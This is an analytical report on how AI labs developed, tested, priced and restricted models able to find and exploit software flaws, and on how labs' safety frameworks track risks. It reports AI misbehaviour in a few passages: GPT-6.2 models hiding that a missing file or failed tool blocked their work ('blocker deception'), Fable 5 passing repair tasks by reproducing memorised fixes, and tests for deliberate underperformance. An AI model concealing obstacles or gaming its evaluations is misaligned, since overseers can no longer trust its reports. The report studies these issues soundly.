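### OpenAI's move to direct training

In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, the company called the model the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first that OpenAI classed as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The statement covers finding flaws and does not mention exploits. OpenAI published these scores with it:

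| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Capture-the-flag security puzzles | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.3-Codex gained 10 points on the security puzzles and 13 points on Terminal-Bench. A model that is better at using a command line will usually be better at these puzzles too, so the new security training may have contributed most of the 10 points or hardly any of them.

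It became much clearer over the summer that OpenAI was aiming at exploit writing. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained for exploit development and other security research. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, and it led the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym by about half as much as Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scores don't establish that general progress matters twice as much as specialisation. The settings for the GPT-6 Cyber test are unclear, and OpenAI may have included security tasks in Astra's training, since it had already done so for a general coding model in February. A specialised model can also score higher just because it refuses less.

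At OpenAI, exploit writing therefore seems to have started as a by-product of better coding and later become a target. Anthropic's history is harder to classify because the company sold a model with record exploit scores to selected customers while trying to limit the same skill in its cheaper models.

### Why Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 the week after it announced Mythos Preview, and described it as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. But Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, which is evidence against the idea that exploit skill simply follows coding skill. Wang and colleagues also recorded how long each model worked.

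| ExploitGym result | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 66.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Average calls to the model per task | 286 | 54 |
| Average cost per task | $21.76 | $3.40 |

The headline gap of 15 exploits to 7 could be luck. If the two models were equally good and their successes were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time. But luck is a very poor explanation for the gap of 36 to 9 in secrets fetched through any flaw, so Opus 4.7 probably did perform worse.

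Refusals don't seem to be the reason. Wang and colleagues ran the test under programmes that switch off the labs' filters for approved researchers. They reported 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, but none from Opus 4.7.

The evidence is much stronger for early stopping, which Wang and colleagues noticed in the records of the attempts. Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits in the first half hour and gained little by working for an hour or more, but Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average. Early stopping would also explain why the gap was so much wider for secrets fetched through any flaw, because a model that gives up on the assigned flaw and ends the session has no time to find another one by chance.

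The model may have stopped early because of its training. Anthropic said at launch that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The company did not describe the method or say how well it worked. Such training could make a model classify flaws as harmless too quickly, which would not be counted as a refusal. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped early on many tasks, so early stopping is not a reliable sign of deliberate suppression.

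Opus 4.7 still had some of the skill. In Cheng and colleagues' smart-contract test, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit a contract called Truebit. Each model had eight attempts in that test but only one in ExploitGym, and the extra attempts may have made up for some of Opus 4.7's early stopping. Rerunning ExploitGym with prompts to keep going would show how much of the drop was due to a lack of persistence.

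If Anthropic's experiment did work, coding and exploit writing can be separated to some degree, but a lab may not be able to keep them apart for long. Three months later, Opus 5, which Anthropic says had no cyber training, wrote exploits in more than half of its Firefox attempts.

### Restricted access as a product

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit who can use their most capable security models, and both charge for access. OpenAI says it limits access because the purpose of a request is rarely clear from the request itself. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may be preparing a fix or an attack. Strict filters get in the way of honest security work, so OpenAI vets users and allows those it approves to do more.

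OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In the same announcement, it committed $10 million in credits to defenders and promoted Aardvark, a security agent it called the first of its Codex Security products. It now sells GPT-6 Cyber through a later programme, Daybreak.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. After an initial period of free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

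A week later Anthropic started selling one model in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5, the general release, would not perform cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards. In October, Anthropic reorganised its access scheme into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November models follow the same pattern, and only vetted organisations get Mythos.

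These programmes do limit misuse, and Anthropic presumably gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to far more people in April. But free credits followed by a premium price are also a normal way to win business customers, and these customers include some of the largest companies in the world.

The arrangement gives a lab little reason to remove exploit skill, even if it never meant to create it. When the skill comes with general training, the lab can block it in the general product and sell it in the restricted one without building a second model. Removing it during training, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7, would mean losing the restricted product or training a separate model for it.

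Customers also push for looser limits. Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities so that ordinary programmers could write safer software. It expected the model's security filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic still blocked exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need more often.

Some evidence suggests that labs compete for these customers. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model for Trusted Access. OpenAI must have started on that model before the announcement, so this looks more like two labs pursuing the same market than one copying the other.

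### Do defenders need exploits?

Defenders have a serious argument for wanting models that can write exploits. According to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and dangerous, which helps a security team with a thousand reports decide what to fix first.

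Epoch AI found some support for this among companies that used Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, said the model raised few false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model could test a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks also reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose which minor flaws to fix. These are reports from partners with early access, not controlled comparisons, but a lower rate of false alarms would save experts a lot of time.

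A failed exploit is much less informative. Mythos Preview was still solving new ExploitGym tasks after two hours, so a team that stopped there would have put some dangerous flaws at the bottom of its list. Results also depend on the model, since Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws in ExploitGym that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that no other model did. A defender can safely move a flaw up the list when a model exploits it, but should be slow to move one down because a model failed to exploit it.

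An exploit also does not fix the vulnerability it uses. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test of how well Fable 5 could fix vulnerabilities. Endor Labs, the security vendor where Compagna works, gave the model 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Each task required it to remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. Fable 5 passed the tests for working software on 59.8% of tasks and the security tests on only 19.0%.

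The low security score had little to do with safeguards, because Fable 5 did not refuse any task. It ran out of time on 15 tasks, but two of those passed the security tests anyway, and solving the other 13 would have raised the security score by about 7 points at most. Compagna also confirmed cheating on 38 tasks. In 33 of these, the model reproduced a published fix memorised from its training data, in one case character for character, so some of its apparent skill at repair was recall. But it also solved four tasks that no earlier combination of model and harness had solved, and Compagna thinks those solutions were probably genuine.

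Compagna contrasts these results with Anthropic's launch chart, whose four security tests mostly measured offensive skills such as triggering flaws and writing exploits. The criticism is fair, because a customer could easily read "strong at cybersecurity" as "writes secure code", and the chart contained little evidence of secure coding.

Endor Labs' test shows that a model can be among the best at exploiting software and still be unremarkable at securing it. The 19.0% does not prove that work on exploits had crowded out work on repair. Fable 5 finished in the middle of the leaderboard, so other models had much the same weakness, and there is no earlier version of Fable with less exploit skill to compare it with. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking.

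The defenders' argument justifies giving exploit-writing ability to people who have many flaws to sort through, and it gives labs a respectable reason to train for it deliberately. It is a weaker reason to include exploit scores in the launch announcement for a general model, because most customers who read the announcement can't use the skill.

### How much did exploit scores matter?

OpenAI announced direct training on vulnerabilities in February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. ExploitBench and ExploitGym didn't come out until May, so competition on those two benchmarks can't have caused either the training or the model.

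Older security tests could have had some influence. OpenAI listed its capture-the-flag score next to its coding scores in February, and Anthropic used CyberGym to advertise Mythos Preview in April. But in both announcements, the labs compared their new models' security scores only with their own earlier models' scores. That is weaker evidence of a race between labs than Terminal-Bench, where two labs' coding models were already competing directly.

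Exploit scores are a more plausible influence after May, when labs began publishing them beside their rivals' results. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for exploit development, and in September it published a launch table comparing OpenAI's exploit scores with Anthropic's. But OpenAI was also selling to security teams, which would want better exploits even without a leaderboard. Outsiders can't tell which pressure led OpenAI to train the model.

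A clearer sign that labs aimed at exploit writing would be a model that improved on the public tests but not in the work customers pay for. GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closest, with a higher exploit score but weaker vulnerability reports, though a single model is weak evidence.

Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence on whether labs aimed at exploit writing. It told customers that Opus 5 remained behind Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity and presented this as a safety advantage, so a lab can sometimes advertise a low exploit score. Anthropic could do this because it already had a strong score from Mythos 5. Its researchers also called for more benchmarks like ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview had just come first, and offered to support their development. They argued, correctly, that responsible release requires better measurement, but a lab at the top of a ranking also benefits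 when the ranking gets more attention.

Competition on coding is probably enough to explain most of the growth in models' ability to write exploits up to April 2026. OpenAI had begun to target part of that ability by then, and was openly training for exploits by August. Public exploit scores may have led OpenAI to start sooner or put in more effort, but no published evidence separates their effect from that of demand for security products. Nothing so far shows that a lab trained for exploits because of a benchmark.

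## What does price competition change?

In June 2026, Semafor reported that AI was facing its first price war. Anthropic's new Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's open-weight V4. Some customers had started using expensive models only for complex work and cheap open ones for everything else, which cut their bills by up to 95%. OpenAI was considering large price cuts.

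The cuts came over the next five months. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model processed earlier in the same conversation, and labs charge much less for it. The prices up to September come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the November price comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
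|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
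| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after launch, though price cuts often come months after a launch (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper models on the same day. Woolf considered GPT-6 Sol a dud, and a week later OpenAI replaced it with a better model that cost half as much for cached input. In November, OpenAI cut its flagship's input and output prices to match those Anthropic had set for Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier.

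### Why prices fell

Cheap Chinese models are one common explanation. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, far below anything in the table at the time. The July cuts fit this explanation well. OpenAI cut Luna by 80%, the mid-range Terra by 20% and Sol not at all, so the discount was largest where an open model was most likely to be good enough. Woolf notes that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost. By late September, GPT-6 Luna cost less than V4 Flash's April price for input, but almost twice as much for output.

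Competition from open models explains the flagship price cuts less well, since few customers would have seen DeepSeek as a replacement for Fable or Astra. Woolf sees a clear tit-for-tat between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the matching prices in November support that. The same-day launches in September are weaker evidence, because neither lab could have built a cheaper model in response to an announcement made that day. Either could have changed its price at the last minute, though.

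Customers also objected to their bills. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* argues that labs were learning businesses would not accept inflated token costs. Complaints matter more when customers can leave, and Woolf points out that many programmers can now switch models by changing one setting.

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing is another possible motive, but a company about to sell shares may want either faster growth, which favours lower prices, or better margins, which favour higher ones.

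The labs credit efficiency for their lower prices. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to run than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If those gains are separate, together they lower costs by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. OpenAI also cited years of earlier improvements, but most of those were presumably in place when it set Luna's first price. Efficiency gains probably let the labs afford the cuts, while competition determined how much of the savings they passed on to customers.

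### Why the price per token misleads

What a customer pays for a task depends on three prices and three quantities:

cost per task = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and at each one the model has to process the whole conversation so far. Most of the tokens in a long task are therefore cached input, and headline prices usually leave out the price of those tokens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25.

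Woolf estimates that this lowered the cost of agentic coding by 70–75%, because cached input makes up 96–99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. That estimate seems too high, since 96–99% is more plausible as a share of tokens than as a share of spending, given how much more output costs than cached input. A job that uses 98 million tokens of cached input, 1 million of new input and 1 million of output would cost $158 with Fable 5 and $84.50 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 47%. That is still a large cut, given that the model's two best-known prices had not changed.

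The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives the cost per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with each model at its highest effort setting. The cost fell 36%, from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra to $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although input and output prices fell only 20%. Cheaper cached input and fewer tokens per task could both have contributed. GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra but cost $1.01 per task, so the price of that level of performance fell by about five sixths in 11 weeks.

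How a customer connects to a model can affect the cost of using it. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the provider, rather than through an intermediary, halved the cost of their exploit tests without affecting the scores. The tests cost more through the intermediary because they did not get the discount on cached input.

Average prices can mislead too. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway gives developers access to many models, showing that the average cost per token in October was 43.3% of its April level. Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models rather than price cuts. Total spending through the gateway still rose, which Woolf attributes to models improving faster than they got cheaper.

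### Selling the score and the cost together

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July launch post for that family of models, promised "stronger performance per dollar". Three weeks later, the company claimed that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower.

In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on the same test at 5% of the cost. The two models had identical input and output prices, so the twentyfold difference must come mainly from how many tokens each used, which depends partly on their different effort settings. IBTimes UK reports that the scores give partial credit, so a cheap model can do well by getting most of an assignment right. Partial work may be much less valuable to a customer who needs the whole assignment done. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With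 Major AI Performance Upgrades* misreported OpenAI's claim, describing Astra as 5% cheaper instead of 95% cheaper.

Cost per task is a better measure than price per token, but it leaves out the customer's own time. Suppose someone has to check every attempt and runs the model again whenever the result isn't good enough. If attempts are independent, the average cost of an acceptable result is

(model cost + checking cost) / chance of success

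If checking is free, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per acceptable result, while one that costs $20 and succeeds 80% of the time costs $25. If each check takes $50 of a lawyer's time, the figures rise to $102 and $87.50, and the more expensive model is the better buy. A chart of score against model cost would still make the $1 model look like the better buy because it leaves out the cost of checking.

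### What this competition rewards

Labs can lower the cost of a task by making a model use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) says that with every generation since GPT-5, the company has aimed to handle longer tasks with fewer tokens. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens, so being concise evidently did no harm there. But GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its vulnerability reports were shorter. If a benchmark doesn't reward explanation, leaving it out will seem to save money without making the work worse.

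Cost competition also favours small models. OpenAI suggests using Sol to plan a software change and Luna to write and test the code. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A lab that can get nearly the same score from a smaller model has a strong reason to work on shrinking models, and customers benefit if the smaller model is also nearly as good on their own work.

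A lab can only advertise cost per task if it can define a task and score the result. Office work with definite answers suits this well. One task in AA-AnalystAgent, a spreadsheet analysis benchmark, requires a model to calculate California Medicaid's spending on medical transport from expenditure reports. OpenAI's November launch relied heavily on spreadsheets, legal assignments and finance. According to PYMNTS, Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first on legal and tax benchmarks at less than half the frontier price. But businesses pay well for this work, so labs would probably pursue it even if they didn't advertise cost per task. OpenAI also promoted better writing and design, which are harder to score.

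There is still a market for expensive models. Fable 5.2 uses far more tokens than most competitors, but it beat Astra by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic seems to have chosen to sell the highest-scoring model, and OpenAI to sell a slightly lower-scoring one for much less money.

### Is anything being crowded out?

Price competition could lead labs to save money on things that customers don't see when they compare models by score and cost. Monitoring and misuse filters, for example, use computing that a lab has to pay for, but they don't raise its benchmark scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of neglect, but labs don't publish what they spend on safeguards per task, so outsiders can't tell whether that spending fell as prices did.

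OpenAI's behaviour in August is evidence against a simple version of this worry. Soon after the Luna price cut, the company suspected that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* (ITPro) reports that the company paused internal uses of the model that could not meet stricter controls, and monitored Astra's reasoning and actions for signs of risk. These measures took time and computing power during a price war. But the pause was short, and *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported Astra's release about a month later.

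The November release is some evidence in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides that something stopped it from doing its work. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, the new models did this more often than their predecessors in two tests, for example when a file was missing or a search tool did not work. OpenAI released them anyway and said it would investigate over the following days and weeks.

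Pressure to finish tasks cheaply could encourage this behaviour. A model that stops to report a missing file has not completed the task, while one that glosses over the problem may be credited with completing it. But a careless grader in training could produce the same fault without any price competition, and OpenAI has not published a cause. The episode does show that a model can get cheaper and score higher while becoming less honest about failure, which a chart of score against cost would not reveal.

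Woolf thinks the cheaper models' output quality has not suffered. So there is little evidence of crowding out so far, and what there is concerns the models' honesty more than their skills.

### Attacks get cheaper too

A lab cannot make a model more efficient at spreadsheets without also making it cheaper to use for hacking. Both involve long tasks with many tool calls, so both cost less when the model takes fewer steps or the price of cached input falls.

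The clearest figures come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hardened against attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost:

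| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost fell by 61% in 11 weeks. If AISI used OpenAI's list prices, price cuts alone can't explain the whole drop. OpenAI had cut the price of new input and output by 20% and of cached input by 60%, so the tokens in a $168 run would have cost between $210 and $420 at the old prices. The newer model must also have used fewer tokens, or fewer of the expensive ones. How much each factor contributed depends on the share of cached input, which was probably large, since the median run used 73.1 million tokens at an average of only $2.30 per million.

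GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

These are not the prices of breaking into a real company, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The fall in cost is more informative than the cost itself, as long as both models were tested on the same network.

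Lower prices can also make attacks more likely to succeed. In AISI's earlier tests on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, models got further as their token budgets grew, up to 100 million tokens. So when tokens get cheaper, the same money buys more steps of the attack.

### What an exploit costs

ExploitBench tests whether AI models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the full test cost about $36,428 for Claude Mythos Preview and $3,075 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. A crude estimate of the cost per successful exploit is therefore about $1,700 for Mythos Preview and $1,500 for GPT-5.5, which would suggest that the two models were almost equally good value.

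However, the Mythos Preview figures don't cover the same runs. Cheng and colleagues got the total of 21 flaws by combining the runs with and without extra prompts. The $36,428 pays for 122 runs at $298.59 each, the average cost Lee and Brumley give for runs with the prompts. The next table matches costs with successes, assuming the set without prompts had the planned 123 runs.

| Runs | Total cost | Flaws fully exploited | Cost per flaw |
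|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview without extra prompts | About $25,100 | 18 | About $1,400 |
| Mythos Preview with extra prompts | $36,428 | 16 | About $2,300 |
| Mythos Preview, both sets | About $61,500 | 21 | About $2,900 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, from the paper | About $1,200 | 1 | About $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, from The Decoder | $3,075 | 2 | About $1,500 |

The two GPT-5.5 rows also differ. The paper gives an average of about $10 per run and The Decoder's total works out to $25 per run, so they probably describe different sets of runs. A cost per flaw based on one or two successes is very uncertain.

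Someone with $25,000 also could not use GPT-5.5 to get 18 exploits. Lee and Brumley's results suggest that OpenAI could not close the gap by spending more on computing, although The Decoder suggests it could. The weaker models usually failed for reasons other than running out of turns, and they stalled at the same stage with very different amounts of their budgets left. The cost per exploit has no useful upper limit for flaws beyond a model's ability.

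These averages also include the money spent on failures. GPT-5.5's one success in the paper cost $17.80. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three attempts without extra prompts, at a median cost of $43. Someone who knew in advance which flaws were easy would pay far less than the averages suggest. Even the averages are low compared with the $10,000 Google offers for the first working exploit for each of these flaws. The bounty has requirements that the benchmark doesn't, but it roughly indicates what such work was worth when people had to do it.

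### How far behind are the open models?

A lab that restricts who uses its own models can't stop people from downloading open-weight ones. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models trailed the closed frontier in cyber skill by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

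The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in these attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier when Anthropic released it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests.

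The open models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Models compared | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

This comparison leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed, so it is weak evidence about the hardest work. A 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running a downloaded model depends on the hardware.

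Open models may take longer than the estimated 4 to 7 months to match today's leaders. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and open developers may need more time to repeat those jumps. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. On AISI's timetable they would arrive between January and April, so his forecast allows for a longer delay.

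Price competition may make this lag matter more. Cheap open models push frontier labs to lower their prices, and lower prices make it easier for customers to stay with models that a lab can monitor. But competition also rewards open developers for releasing stronger models quickly, and nobody can withdraw those models or restore safeguards that a user has removed.

### Did OpenAI put a restricted ability on general sale?

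OpenAI announced its restricted security model in *GPT-6 Cyber* on 5 November. Twelve days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to paying customers. PYMNTS accused OpenAI of selling comparable abilities to the public after calling them too risky for general release, and warned that anyone probing a bank's customer portal could now use them.

The charge is partly right. OpenAI itself says both GPT-6.2 models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to CoinGape, and Astra's Zero Energy results show that the underlying model is strong. But "comparable" is a judgement, because PYMNTS doesn't cite a test that compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Cyber.

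The warning about bank portals goes further than the evidence. OpenAI says its public models restrict certain high-risk security requests, that approved defenders can get wider access through Daybreak, and that it has strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that users need separate verification for cybersecurity functions. Ordinary customers therefore bought a model that has the cybersecurity abilities but should refuse to use them for those customers.

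Whether that is safe depends on how well the safeguards hold up against someone determined to get around them. AISI's test did not measure this because it ran without the safeguards. OpenAI's standard filters stopped every ExploitGym attempt by GPT-5.5 in May, which is encouraging, but the purpose of those attempts was not disguised.

OpenAI had taken the larger step in September, when it began selling GPT-6 Astra. That model had already reached the Critical threshold, and it too could break into Zero Energy with its safeguards off. The November release mainly made that ability faster and cheaper. Anyone who got past the safeguards could expect to pay about 40% of what the same attack would have cost in September.

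## Which risks get measured, and which are left out?

OpenAI has defined thresholds for a model's ability to attack computer systems but not for its ability to manipulate people. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a threshold for making people dependent on AI, concentrating power or displacing workers. Labs may be focusing on the risks they can measure, or they may have started with the risks that worried them most and built tests for those.

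### What the labs track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The table compares both with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

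| Danger | OpenAI, main policy (April 2025) | OpenAI, legal document (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level and a lower level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | In scope, but no tiers of their own | Same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
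| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Two critical levels |
| Manipulation | Left out | In scope, no tiers | Critical level, exploratory |
| Loss of control | Research only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Lower level for stealth and situational awareness |

OpenAI has set thresholds for the dangers it tracks and measures those dangers whenever it releases a major new model. It studies how to measure the "research only" dangers but sets no threshold for them. Google DeepMind's critical levels mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Its lower levels cover harm that is significant but not severe.

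When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) relies on a safety roadmap and published Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR has reviewed one report's section on misalignment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers the reports and roadmap valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, similarly criticises Google's policy for depending on internal judgement with little external accountability.

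### How a lab decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can then order slower checks, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. An internal group of leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to management. Even for cyber risks, the decision doesn't rest on a single score. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, which is a weaker claim than having measured them.

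OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe tasks that a model can or cannot do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and testers can approximate such tasks fairly closely. Google DeepMind defines its cyber level by whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". That harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their victims defend themselves, so testing the model can only partly establish whether it has reached the level.

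Tests for biological weapons are less direct, because evaluators cannot ask a model to make a weapon and check whether it works. OpenAI tests whether a model can give useful information about five stages of the process, including fixing problems in the laboratory, and whether it can use relevant tools. But its High threshold depends on whether the model would give a novice meaningful help beyond what was available in 2021, which a set of questions can only approximate. Google DeepMind uses several kinds of evidence, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes outside tests and a check for whether the model recognised an evaluation or deliberately underperformed.

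A lab can look for evidence of automated AI research in its own rate of progress. Google DeepMind may do this because it doubts that any outsider would put much more effort than Google into getting its models to do AI research. No public benchmark could measure whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds, which is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

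### What happened to persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not say that persuasion was impossible to measure. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

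Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said it had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four risk areas in the company's framework.

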